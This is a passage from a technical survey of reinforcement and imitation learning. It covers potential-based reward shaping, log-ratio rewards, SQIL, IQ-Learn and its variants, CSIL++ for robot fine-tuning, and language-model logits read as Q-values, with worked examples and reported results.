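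The distinction matters because this potential depends on the action. The sum still telescopes to Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), but the subtracted term now differs between actions. Suppose the demonstrated action has a true Q-value of 1 and a potential of 1, while another action has a Q-value of 0.9 and a potential of 0. The shaped Q-values are 0 and 0.9, so an agent that picks the action with the larger value learns to avoid the demonstrated one. Brys and colleagues cite a proof that action-dependent potentials preserve the ranking of policies. Behboudian and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, show that the agent must also correct for the potential when it chooses an action, in effect by adding Φ(s,a) back. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) also notes that such potentials are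 not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

Potentials that depend only on the state avoid this problem. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022) uses a value function learned from demonstrations of a related task as the potential for a new one, and trains it toward zero in unfamiliar states to keep the agent from exploring too far from familiar ones. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), Suay, Brys and colleagues compared the similarity measure with potentials from inverse reinforcement learning and found that the latter can be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

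Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, learn the potential from a vision language model's judgements. In principle, even if every judgement is wrong, the best policy stays the same as long as final states have zero potential. Using the judgements as the reward itself would be much riskier.

### Human feedback as shaping

Bahrpeyma argues that the best-known methods for training an agent with human praise and scolding don't add the feedback to a task reward, although such training is often called shaping. TAMER trains the agent to maximize the feedback it predicts, with no task reward. Advise treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. COACH treats it as an advantage, because trainers tend to judge an action against what the agent can currently do, and so praise it early in training and ignore the same action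 later. The shaping theorem doesn't apply to any of the three as they stand. Bahrpeyma's survey covers a selection of papers rather than the results of a systematic search, so it may have missed methods that do add feedback to a task reward.

The theorem helps to explain why changing standards cause trouble. The advantage under a policy is the reward shaped with that policy's value function as the potential. If the policy never changed, an agent could safely maximize a trainer's advantage judgements as if they were rewards. But as the policy improves, its value function changes, and so does the potential. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential may change during training if each step adds γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s), where k counts the steps. The same potential then applies when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves, so the terms still cancel. They don't cancel if a trainer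 judges both states in each step by the trainer's current standard, and that standard changes between steps.

### The log-ratio as a shaped reward

The log-ratio of a soft-optimal expert has the form of a shaped reward, r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s), where r is the expert's unknown reward and the potential V is the soft value function for that reward. Watson and colleagues derive this as a form of shaping, and *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The theorem also holds for soft values because the shaping terms cancel in the same way with or without a KL penalty in the return.

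The corridor, with the coin toss as reference and β = 0.1, gives these numbers:

| Square and action | Reward | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Start, go | 0 | 0.044 |
| Start, wait | 0 | −0.081 |
| Middle, go | 1 | 0.048 |
| Middle, wait | 0 | −0.095 |

The reward distinguishes only the last step to the goal, while the log-ratio gives immediate feedback on every move. The discounted log-ratios for going twice add up to 0.044 + 0.9 × 0.048 = 0.087, which equals the ordinary return of 0.9 minus the soft value of the start state, 0.813.

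In ordinary shaping, the designer adds a hint to a known reward, and learning from that reward eventually corrects a bad hint. With a log-ratio, the learner knows only the sum of the reward and the shaping term. For any function Φ, subtracting the shaping term γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) from the log-ratio gives a reward under which the expert is soft-optimal. With Φ = 0, that reward is the log-ratio itself. The learner has no separate task reward that could reveal the expert's mistakes.

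The log-ratio also depends on the environment in which the expert acted. Ordinary shaping uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. The log-ratio instead uses the average of V over the next states expected in the expert's environment. If the dynamics change, for example because the floor becomes slippery, that average is no longer correct, and the log-ratio is generally no longer a shaped version of the original reward. Watson and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise for teaching one robot one task.

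### Exact re-optimization returns the same policy

It is tempting to clone an expert, compute the clone's log-ratios and run reinforcement learning on them in the hope of a better policy. If the learner uses the same reference and temperature and optimizes exactly, it gets the clone back. Let π be the clone and β log(π/π_ref) the new reward, and suppose that π never takes an action that the reference never takes. The penalized return of any policy π' is then the expected discounted sum of

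β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β log(π'(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = −β log(π'(a|s)/π(a|s))

The reference policy cancels, as it does in distillation. Each term, averaged over the actions π' takes, is −β KL(π' ‖ π), which is never positive and is zero only when the two policies agree in that state. The best possible return is therefore zero, and π achieves it from every state.

This argument does not use the transition probabilities, so exact re-optimization would return π even on a slippery floor, where the expert's true reward might favour a different policy.

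One way to change the outcome is to train at a temperature β' lower than the β in the reward, which Watson and colleagues require for improving on the clone. For a single decision, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the advantages, so with the even reference, the policy at the fork again moves from 80% to 94% left. If the learner drops the penalty, it maximizes the sum of log-ratios, and by the shaping theorem, the best policy for this sum is also the best for the unknown reward. In the corridor, the learner would always go, even though the expert went only 78% of the time from the start state. A learner can thus surpass its expert without seeing a reward, provided that the expert was soft-optimal and the environment stays the same.

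A lower temperature also gives the agent an incentive to return to familiar states. An agent that follows the clone earns (β − β') KL(π ‖ π_ref) per step after the penalty. This reward is positive where the clone has learned from the demonstrations to differ from the reference. It is zero in unfamiliar states if the clone falls back on the reference there, as Watson and colleagues design it to do. When the temperatures are equal, the reward is zero in both kinds of state, so the incentive disappears.

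Changing the reference has a similar effect. Watson and colleagues compute the reward against a uniform reference, but policies diverged when trained with that reference, so they penalize departures from the clone during training. At the fork, this raises the probability from 80% to 94% even with equal temperatures, because the clone's preference counts twice, in the reward and in the reference.

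New states can also help if the learner is an imperfect copy of π. The return above adds up the learner's disagreements with π in the states the learner reaches, whereas behavioural cloning counts only errors in the expert's states. Training on log-ratios therefore resembles DAgger, with π instead of the expert labelling the states the learner visits. However, π's labels are unreliable in states that no demonstration covers. Watson and colleagues sometimes revise the log-ratio reward as new data arrive, to stop the learner from exploiting errors in those labels. Other approximations, such as stopping training early, also prevent the learner from matching π exactly, but they don't guarantee a better policy.

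## Fitting a Q-function to expert trajectories

Log-ratio methods derive values from a finished policy. Another approach is to train a Q-function on the expert's trajectories and derive the policy from it. Unlike behavioural cloning, this approach takes into account where actions lead, because the Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the value of the next state.

### SQIL and its constant rewards

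The simplest method is SQIL, with its made-up rewards of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the agent's own. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, keep both kinds of transition in a replay buffer, the store from which a Q-learning program draws its training data, and make each batch half expert data and half agent data. Soft Q-learning then reduces the squared soft Bellman error

(Q(s,a) − r − γV(s'))², where V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))

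The agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), using a temperature of 1. It gets a bonus for entropy instead of a penalty for departing from a uniform reference policy. This substitution changes the return only by a constant at each step.

In a demonstrated state, the expert's action gets a higher reward than any other, so the agent learns to copy it. In an unfamiliar state, every action gets a reward of 0, but actions that lead back toward demonstrated states have higher Q-values because of the rewards that follow. Reddy and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game by starting the car at right angles to the track, which never happened in the demonstrations. SQIL's average score was 375, compared with 480 for the expert and −45 for a cloned policy, which tended to drive straight onto the grass. From the usual starting position, cloning did about as well as SQIL (698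 and 704).

The rewards of 1 and 0 look arbitrary, but they follow from adding a penalty to behavioural cloning. Cloning maximizes log π(a|s), which here equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Reddy and colleagues consider a version that also penalizes λx², where x = Q(s,a) − γV(s') is the reward that the Q-function implies for that step. The loss on an expert transition is then

λx² − x + V(s) − γV(s') = λ(x − 1/(2λ))² − 1/(4λ) + V(s) − γV(s')

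The squared term is a soft Bellman error with a constant reward of 1/(2λ), which is 1 when λ is ½. This constant depends only on the strength of the penalty, not on the task. With γ = 1, the last two terms telescope along the trajectory to the value of its first state, which SQIL omits.

In the corridor, if we ignore the entropy bonus and the agent's own data, a two-step demonstration gives the middle square a value of 1 and the start a value of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while the true values are 1 and 0.9. SQIL's values fall as the agent approaches the goal because fewer rewarded steps remain. The agent still chooses correctly, since waiting at the start is worth only 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. But once it imitates well, its own copies of the expert's steps enter the buffer with a reward of 0. The average reward for going drops to ½, and the values drop to 0.5 and 0.95. Reddy and colleagues found that this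 decay did no harm if they stopped training when the Bellman error levelled off. SQIL's Q-function can thus rank the actions within a state, but it is unreliable for comparing states.

### How IQ-Learn removes the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, let the Q-function determine the reward instead of fixing it in advance. They begin with an objective from inverse reinforcement learning:

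max_r min_π E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The two averages run over the state–action pairs that the expert and the policy π visit, with later steps discounted. H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy. For a given reward r, the inner minimization finds the policy that earns the most reward plus entropy. The outer maximization finds the reward under which the expert does best relative to that policy. The regularizer ψ is a penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit. Solving this problem directly means running reinforcement learning for every candidate reward, or training the reward and policy against each other, as adversarial imitation does.

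Garg and colleagues avoid both by rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]

The inverse soft Bellman operator maps each Q-function to the only reward for which it is soft-optimal. Each reward also has exactly one soft-optimal Q-function, so we can search over Q-functions instead of rewards.

This makes the inner minimization easy. For a given Q, the best policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and no reinforcement learning is necessary to find it. The reward plus entropy that this policy collects is its value at the start, so E_π[r] + H(π) = (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)], where the factor 1 − γ turns a discounted sum into an average. Substituting both results leaves an objective with only Q in it:

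J(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)]

Here φ(x) is x minus the regularizer's penalty on a reward of x. J is concave in the Q-values (with a quadratic penalty, as long as the implied rewards stay below a certain limit). Gradient ascent therefore can't get stuck at a poor local maximum in a small problem with a table of Q-values, but it might with a neural network.

The regularizer determines how the method measures the difference between the expert's visits and the learner's. Bounding the reward gives the total variation distance. Limiting how quickly the reward can change between similar inputs gives the Wasserstein distance. Garg and colleagues mostly use a squared penalty, φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which gives the χ² divergence. The best reward for a given policy is then

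r(s,a) = 2α(1 − ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a))

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the discounted frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit the pair. The reward is zero wherever the two frequencies match. It therefore measures how far the learner still is from the expert, on a scale set by α. The entropy bonus usually keeps the match from being perfect.

### The algorithm, with one update by hand

Each training step takes a batch of transitions, computes V from the current Q-values and updates the network's weights by gradient ascent on J. If actions are continuous, the sum inside V is intractable, so a separate policy network is trained to approximate exp(Q − V) using the soft actor-critic update. After training, the policy is exp(Q − V) or, for continuous actions, the policy network. The reward for a transition is Q(s,a) − γV(s').

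The online and offline variants differ in how they estimate the starting value. By the telescoping argument, (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)] equals the average of V(s) − γV(s') over the visits of any policy with the same starting states. The online variant averages over a mixture of expert and agent transitions, which requires acting in the environment. The offline variant uses only expert transitions. With the squared penalty, each of them then contributes

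log π(a|s) − (Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²/(4α)

to the objective. This is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on the size of the implied reward, much like the derivation of SQIL. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this overlap to interpret supervised fine-tuning of language models as a form of IQ-Learn.

Suppose the recording contains a single step, from the corridor's middle square to the goal, which has a value of 0. Let α = 1 and start with Q(go) = Q(wait) = 0, so that V = ln 2 = 0.693 and the agent goes half the time. The objective is Q(go) − V − Q(go)²/4. Its slope with respect to Q(go) is 1 − π(go) − Q(go)/2 = 0.5, and its slope with respect to Q(wait) is −π(wait) = −0.5. A gradient step of size 1 changes the Q-values to 0.5 and −0.5. V rises to 0.813, and the agent now goes with probability 0.731. The implied reward for going is 0.5. Waiting leaves the agent in the middle square, so its implied reward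 is −0.5 − 0.9 × 0.813 = −1.23.

After many such steps, the policy chooses "go" almost every time. Q(go) returns toward 0, because the likelihood can barely increase further and the penalty favours small rewards. Q(wait) keeps falling without limit, but ever more slowly. In the original corridor, an agent that always goes has Q-values of 1 for going and 0.9 for waiting. IQ-Learn has found the right action, but its Q-values don't show that waiting once would reduce the return by only 0.1.

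### Results from 2021 and later tests

Garg and colleagues tested the online variant on simulated walking robots with one demonstration per task. They compared it with GAIL, which trains a classifier to tell the learner from the expert and uses its output as a reward, and with ValueDICE, which also learns a Q-function but trains the policy adversarially. The scores, as of 2021, are total environment rewards, which none of the learners saw:

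| Task | IQ-Learn | ValueDICE | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,546 | 3,312 | 3,253 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,077 | 3,836 | 3,080 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 5,134 | 3,843 | 4,014 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 4,363 | 1,806 | 2,299 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 5,227 | 645 | 233 | 5,313 |

On the humanoid, behavioural cloning reached only 2,057 even with ten demonstrations. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 19 on Pong (the expert scored 21), 320 on Breakout (376) and 3,025 on BeamRider (4,295). The offline variant matched the expert on Acrobot, a simple swing-up task, using only every 20th step of a single trajectory.

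The implied rewards had a correlation with the true rewards of 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL's rewards and 0.72 for SQIL's. The Hopper comparison used totals for whole episodes, so it shows that the implied reward can be used to distinguish good episodes from bad ones, but not that the reward for each step is correct.

In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) found IQ-Learn less reliable. When they computed its objective without the telescoping step, it did poorly on Hopper, Walker and a simulated Atlas robot, three tasks in which episodes often end early because the robot falls.

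### What the penalty decides

The objective has a unique solution under Garg and colleagues' assumptions, but that solution may not be the expert's true Q-function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that without the penalty, the objective is the same as behavioural cloning's. As with log-ratios, adding 10 to both Q-values in the middle square doesn't change the policy. Only the penalty discourages this change, because the implied reward for going rises by 10. IQ-Learn therefore sets the level of each state's value by favouring small rewards, but the expert's rewards may have been quite different. Kang notes that knowing the true reward of one action in each state would determine the correct levels.

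Random transitions also bias the penalty. It squares Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], but each recorded transition shows only one of the possible next states. Using that single sample adds, on average, γ² times the variance of V(s') to the square. Kang derives this bias for squared Bellman errors, and the same algebra applies here. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10, and γ = 0.9, the extra term is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, even if the implied reward is zero. The learner can reduce this term by giving lucky and unlucky outcomes similar values, even if their true values differ.

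This bias disappears if each action has only one possible result, as in chip placement, where a program positions a chip's components. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) fits IQ-Learn to expert trajectories and uses Q(s,a) − γV(s') as a reward model. The arbitrary state levels matter less in a reward model because changing them only adds a potential-based shaping term to the reward.

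In continuous control, Garg and colleagues' implementation also differs from their derivation. It penalizes the implied reward on the agent's transitions as well as the expert's, because this made learning more stable. Al-Hafez and colleagues showed, by completing the square, that if both kinds of data have equal weight and the penalty has strength c, the method pulls the implied reward toward 1/c on expert transitions and toward −1/c on the agent's. This makes IQ-Learn closely related to SQIL, and the penalty's strength sets the scale of the Q-values. The optimal reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c, whereas with a penalty on expert data alone it has no lower limit for actions that the expert rarely takes.

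Garg and colleagues criticized SQIL because its reward depends on which dataset a transition comes from, which can make training unstable near convergence. The same objection applies to IQ-Learn in continuous control, according to Al-Hafez and colleagues' analysis.

### Episodes that end

The scale of the rewards matters most when an episode can end early. IQ-Learn gives every state that ends an episode a value of 0. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that earns −1 at every step forever has a value of −100, so crashing would look better than continuing. Al-Hafez and colleagues instead assume that the last reward continues forever, which gives a value of −100 if the agent's behaviour ended the episode and 100 if the expert's did. They tested the change on a task in which a point had to reach a target without entering a zone that ends the episode. The corrected version reached the target, which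 the original often failed to do.

Reddy and colleagues also gave final states a value of 0 and saw no consistent harm, both in tasks where ending the episode is a failure and in tasks where it is a success. This may be because SQIL's reward for the agent's own steps is 0, so a crash is worth no more than continuing to behave badly.

LS-IQ also replaces the Bellman target for expert transitions with a constant, the highest possible Q-value, which is 100 in this example. Al-Hafez and colleagues give only an intuitive justification for this, but it significantly improved performance in their experiments. However, the expert's first and last steps now have the same target, so the Q-function isn't trained to show progress through the task. LS-IQ matched or beat the other methods they tested, but that is evidence about its policies more than its values. *RAPID* (2025), which uses LS-IQ to train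 a drone to navigate by camera, reports that estimating the values of final states (goals and collisions) from their own later values often causes instability.

### Actions absent from the data

Demonstrations provide very little information about actions the expert never took, and this is the main danger in fitting Q-functions to them. In a demonstrated state, the likelihood term pushes down the Q-values of all such actions, whether they are harmless or fatal. How far they fall depends on the length of training and on the penalty, as with waiting in the worked example. In states that no demonstration covers, neither the likelihood nor an expert-only penalty applies, so the Q-values depend on how the network generalizes from other states. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value will tend to pick actions that the network overrates.

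Acting in the environment helps because the agent tries the overrated actions, and training on the Bellman error then corrects their Q-values. Reddy and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, by starting the craft in a position that the demonstrations never visited. SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time. Without the agent's own transitions, it succeeded 12% of the time, little better than behavioural cloning at 7%. It reached 47% with transitions from random behaviour instead of the current policy, and 41% when γ was 0, which removed the next state's value from the Q-value target. From the usual starting position, all these versions succeeded at least 82% of the time, so a test that stays close to the demonstrations can easily miss the problem.

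An offline learner can't try out actions to check whether its Q-function overrates them. One safeguard is weighted behavioural cloning, which *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) uses to extract a policy from a learned Q-function. This method copies the actions in the data but weights each one by exp(A(s,a)), where A is the soft advantage. *UNIQ* proves that this gives the soft-optimal policy exp(Q − V), but the proof counts every action once. In a real dataset, actions appear as often as the people or programs that produced the data took them. The method then gives the policy that produced the data multiplied by exp(A), which is the soft-optimal policy with the data's policy as the reference. An action that never appears in the data gets no weight, so the learner can't choose a missing action that the Q-function overrates, but it also can't discover a good one.

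### Flawed and undesirable demonstrations

IQ-Learn treats every recorded step as expert behaviour, so poor demonstrations can make it perform much worse. In *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li et al., 2024), people controlled a simulated robot arm to grasp an object. IQ-Learn succeeded 66.9% of the time when trained on 30 quick demonstrations, but only 27.7% of the time when trained on 30 drawn from both quick and slow ones.

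Their remedy gives each transition a confidence score between 0 and 1, based on the angle between the gripper's movement and the direction of the object. They compared two ways to use the scores. Filtering multiplies a transition's contribution to the expert term by its score. Penalizing assumes that the bad steps come from a separate, worse policy, and gives them a negative implied reward. On the mixed demonstrations, filtering raised the success rate to 82.2% and penalizing raised it to 91.9%. Penalizing also produced rewards that better tracked the quality of the demonstrations. If shorter trajectories are better, a trajectory's total reward should be negatively correlated with its length. The correlation was −0.92 with penalizing and 0.46 with filtering.

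Bu and colleagues say that the scores need neither true rewards nor human supervision, but they use the object's position and assume that a straight path is best. They therefore bring in knowledge of the task much as a hand-written reward would, and they help only where that assumption holds. In a block-stacking task, scoring the approach to the block raised the rate of successful grasps from 32.9% to 66.2%, but success on the whole task rose only from 1.5% to 7.5%. An overly strict limit on the angle marked good steps as noise, which hurt the penalizing version.

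UNIQ learns from labelled demonstrations of what to avoid. It reverses IQ-Learn's objective to find a policy whose visits differ as much as possible from the undesirable ones. The best policy for a given Q is still exp(Q − V), but the objective is no longer concave or convex in Q, so training is no longer guaranteed to avoid poor local optima. Because undesirable demonstrations may be scarce, Hoang and colleagues train mainly on a larger unlabelled dataset and use a classifier to estimate how strongly each step resembles the undesirable behaviour.

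They tested this on simulated robots that earn returns for completing tasks and incur costs for unsafe behaviour. UNIQ had the lowest average cost in all 12 settings, sometimes by a small margin. In one button-pressing task, its cost was 12.2, compared with 61.5 for the next-best method, but its return was 8.8, compared with 22.0. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the undesirable actions left no high-return options. A high Q-value in UNIQ means that an action leads away from known bad behaviour, but the action may still earn a low return.

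### Expert recordings without actions

Videos of experts show states but usually not actions, and a Q-function needs both. Garg and colleagues filled in the missing actions with samples from the learner's current policy. With ten demonstrations, this reached a return of 3,465 on Hopper, close to the expert's. Al-Hafez and colleagues later found that this approach performed poorly on standard benchmarks. They instead trained a model on the agent's own experience to infer which action leads from one state to the next, and used it to label the expert's transitions. With these labels, LS-IQ performed about as well as with the true actions.

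Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025), in *Value from Observations*, avoid guessing the actions by learning V(s) instead of Q(s,a). They combine the expert's recordings with background data, which include actions but may come from a much worse policy. As in SQIL, expert transitions get a reward of 1 and background transitions a reward of 0. TD learning can then estimate V from both datasets, because its update needs only the state, the reward and the next state. A Q-function could learn only from the background data, where every reward is 0. (In another version, a classifier's estimate of how expert-like a state is replaces these rewards.)

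The policy comes from weighted behavioural cloning on the background data, with weights

exp((r + γV(s') − V(s))/λ)

where λ is a temperature. An action gets more weight if it leads to a state with a higher value than expected. The expert's recordings thus influence which background actions the agent copies, although the agent never sees what the expert did. As with UNIQ, it can copy only actions that someone has tried.

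Bloesch and colleagues show that V(s) is the expected discounted sum, over the current and future states, of the probability that a visit to each state came from the expert's data. A state that appears only in the expert's data contributes 1, and one that appears equally often in the expert and background data contributes ½. The expectation is over a mixture of the expert's behaviour and the background policy, so V is not the value function of either one alone. Adding background data can change V even if the expert's data stay the same. Bloesch and colleagues intend the method for an agent that repeatedly collects new background data and learns from them, so the meaning of V shifts from one round to the next.

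## Reading values out of a cloned policy

Q-function methods make poor use of a policy that already works. When Watson and colleagues started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, the policy quickly lost what it had learned from cloning, because the first implied rewards came from a randomly initialised network and the policy adapted to them. Their method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), instead computes the reward as the log-ratio of the cloned policy to a reference policy. They call this "coherent" because the clone is already optimal for the reward when reinforcement learning begins. Other researchers have tried the same idea on language models, which learn by cloning text.

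### Cloning first, then reinforcement learning

CSIL has four steps:

1. Clone the expert, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference where there are no data.
2. Fix the reward as the log-ratio β log(π/π_ref), where π is the clone and the reference is uniform.
3. Train a critic, the network that estimates Q-values, on the demonstrations with this reward.
4. Let the agent act in the environment, and update the critic and the policy by soft reinforcement learning at a lower temperature β'.

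In theory, the critic needs no training at first. As long as the temperature stays at β, the clone's expected log-ratios in later states exactly cancel its penalties there, so the Q-value of an action is just its own log-ratio. Once the temperature drops, rewards and penalties no longer cancel, and the critic has to account for those in later states. Watson and colleagues found that a critic built from the log-ratio wasn't flexible enough, so they train a separate network with TD learning. They also penalise steep slopes in the network at the expert's actions, because those actions should be at the critic's maximum, where it is flat.

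### Falling back to the reference in unseen states

Suppose there are two actions, the reference policy takes each with probability 0.5, and β = 1. In a demonstrated state, a clone that takes the expert's action 90% of the time gives that action a reward of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the other action a reward of ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. In a state that no demonstration covers, the clone should match the reference, which gives both actions a reward of 0. An agent that has strayed therefore gains by returning to the demonstrated states.

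If the clone instead takes some action 99% of the time in the unseen state, that action earns 0.68, more than the expert's action earns on the path. The agent then does best by leaving the path and staying off it. Ordinary neural networks make this likely. Watson and colleagues show that a standard policy for continuous actions typically moves to the limits of the action range outside its data. They instead use a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions, which approximates a stationary Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to a fixed default far from the data. In a small problem with a table of states, counting is enough, because a state with no counts keeps the reference probabilities.

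The reward for demonstrated actions is also reliably positive only when the expert is fairly consistent. At the fork with the even reference, the expert's occasional moves to the right earn a negative reward, even though they are in the demonstrations.

To rule out neural-network errors, Watson and colleagues tested CSIL in a small environment with one start, one goal and one forbidden state. The clone, IQ-Learn and CSIL all matched the expert's score of 1.237. When a random wind that was absent during training was added, the expert's score fell to 0.052. CSIL scored 0.044, while the clone and IQ-Learn each scored 0.002. The clone had learned nothing about the states the wind pushed it into, whereas CSIL could use the environment's dynamics to plan a way back.

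If rewards are positive in a task that ends on success, the agent can collect more reward by prolonging the episode. Watson and colleagues therefore subtract an upper bound on the log-ratio, which makes the reward at every step negative. This isn't potential-based shaping, because the total subtracted grows with the length of the episode. It also assumes that finishing sooner is better, which suits picking up a can but not walking.

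The quality of the clone limits the method in ways that are hard to predict. CSIL solved some control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the clone was ineffective. But when a clone trained on many demonstrations failed to fit a nut onto a peg from camera images, CSIL failed too. Watson and colleagues say they don't yet understand when a clone is good enough to supply the reward.

### Fine-tuning a large robot policy

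Scherer and colleagues applied an improved version, CSIL++, to pi-0.5, a large model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They freeze pi-0.5 and train a small policy beside it, and the robot carries out the average of their two actions. The reward is the log-ratio of the small policy, which they clone from the same demonstrations, so the values don't come from pi-0.5. The more usual design, in which the small policy adds a correction to the large model's action, worked less well here, probably because a clone of the corrections learns pi-0.5's errors more than the expert's behaviour. Its log-ratio separated the expert's steps from the agent's less clearly.

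CSIL++ was tested on six simulated manipulation tasks with 200 demonstrations each, training for 500,000 steps with five random seeds. It reached at least 90% success on five of the six. On Threading, which requires a precise insertion, success rose from 14% to 92%. On Nut Assembly, a long task, it made little progress, averaging about 28% over training, compared with 22% for pi-0.5 alone. Retraining pi-0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations reached about 54% on Nut Assembly but didn't help on Threading.

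The baselines learned from a sparse reward for success. The strongest, ResFit, matched CSIL++ on three tasks and beat it on Mug Cleanup. CSIL++ was the only method that never fell below pi-0.5's performance early in training. Scherer and colleagues also ran the XQC algorithm with the same small policy, cloning and replay-buffer demonstrations as CSIL++, but with a reward of −1 per step instead of the log-ratio and no penalty for departing from the clone. XQC almost never succeeded at Threading. Since the reward and the penalty changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much of CSIL++'s advantage came from the log-ratio.

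In one test, a real robot arm had to push a cube over a finish line without leaving a marked track. CSIL++ was nearly perfect within 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. Given another 50,000 steps of demonstrations instead, pi-0.5 succeeded about half the time. This is a single task with 25 test episodes per evaluation, but it suggests that half an hour of practice can help more than half an hour of further demonstrations.

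CSIL++ isn't entirely free of a reward signal, because in the simulated tasks the episode ends when the simulator reports success. If every step carries a penalty, ending the episode rewards success. The method also still judges behavior by the demonstrations, and Scherer and colleagues warn that it will reinforce an expert's bad habits, such as hesitating.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a form of IQ-Learn

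Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning, so log-ratios are available for language models too. *Beyond Imitation* argues that SFT also fits a Q-function, because its objective is IQ-Learn's with the penalty on reward size removed.

The state is the prompt plus the words written so far, and the action is the next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word). Transitions are deterministic, so with γ = 1 and a temperature of 1, IQ-Learn's objective for an expert answer of T words is

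Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0)

Each bracket is the reward that Q implies for one word. Adding and subtracting V(s_t) inside the sum gives

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)] + Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} [V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0)

The second sum telescopes to V(s_0) − V(s_T), and V(s_T) is zero because the answer is finished. The two V(s_0) terms cancel, leaving only the first sum. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), that sum is the log-probability of the expert's words, which is what SFT maximises.

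The proof works only without the penalty, which was the only part of IQ-Learn that distinguished between Q-functions with the same policy. *Beyond Imitation* also proves that errors in the learned reward are at most proportional to errors in the policy. But this second proof requires a strongly convex penalty, so it doesn't apply when SFT and IQ-Learn coincide.

### The endogenous reward and the missing constant

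A few months earlier, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, had drawn a bolder conclusion from similar algebra. They treat a language model's logits f(s,a) as Q-values and define an "endogenous reward". At a temperature of 1, it is

r(s,a) = f(s,a) − log Σ_{a'} exp(f(s',a'))

where s' is the text after adding the word a. On this view, every language model already contains a reward model, and nobody has to collect human preferences to train one.

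The difficulty is that adding the same constant to every logit in a state doesn't change the probabilities, an ambiguity that Rafailov and colleagues described. Suppose a model has just written a word with a logit of 3, and the two candidates for the next word have logits of 2 and 0. The value of the new state is ln(e² + 1) = 2.13, so the reward for the word just written is 3 − 2.13 = 0.87. If we add 10 to both candidates' logits, the model still picks the first with probability 0.88, but the value of the state rises to 12.13. The reward for the word just written then drops to −9.13, and the reward for whichever word comes next rises by 10.

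Next-word training does little to determine the constant. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in a state always sums to zero, so it never directly pushes all of them up or down together. The constant depends on the network's initialization and on side effects of changing shared weights. Treating the logits as Q-values therefore requires an additional rule that fixes the constant for each possible text.

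Li and colleagues prove that the logits are a solution to the inverse reinforcement learning problem, but acknowledge that the true reward cannot be recovered from behaviour alone. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and identifies the logits with the soft Q-function, on the grounds that next-word training and the inverse problem have the same set of solutions. This shows that the logits are one solution, but adding a constant to all the logits in any state gives another.

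Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, also interpret logits as Q-values, and they add a loss to SFT that rewards a high V(s) in demonstrated states. This loss does depend on the constant, but adding 10 to every logit lowers the loss by 10 without changing any probability, so training pushes the constant up without limit instead of determining it. The loss also raises each logit in proportion to its word's probability, which makes the model more confident. They report better results in mathematics with beam search, which keeps the several most probable partial answers at each step. Beam search compares log-probabilities, which don't depend on the constant, so the added confidence is a more likely explanation for the improvement than better values.

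The constants do cancel when we score whole answers, because the endogenous rewards of an answer add up to its log-probability plus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. Endogenous reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model was to write them. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, they got 70.2% right, against 70.1% for the best specially trained reward model in their comparison and 64.6% for the best alternative without training. Accuracy was high for chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but only 56.7% for mathematics and 53.2% for code. On the hardest comparisons, accuracy was no better than chance (49.4%).

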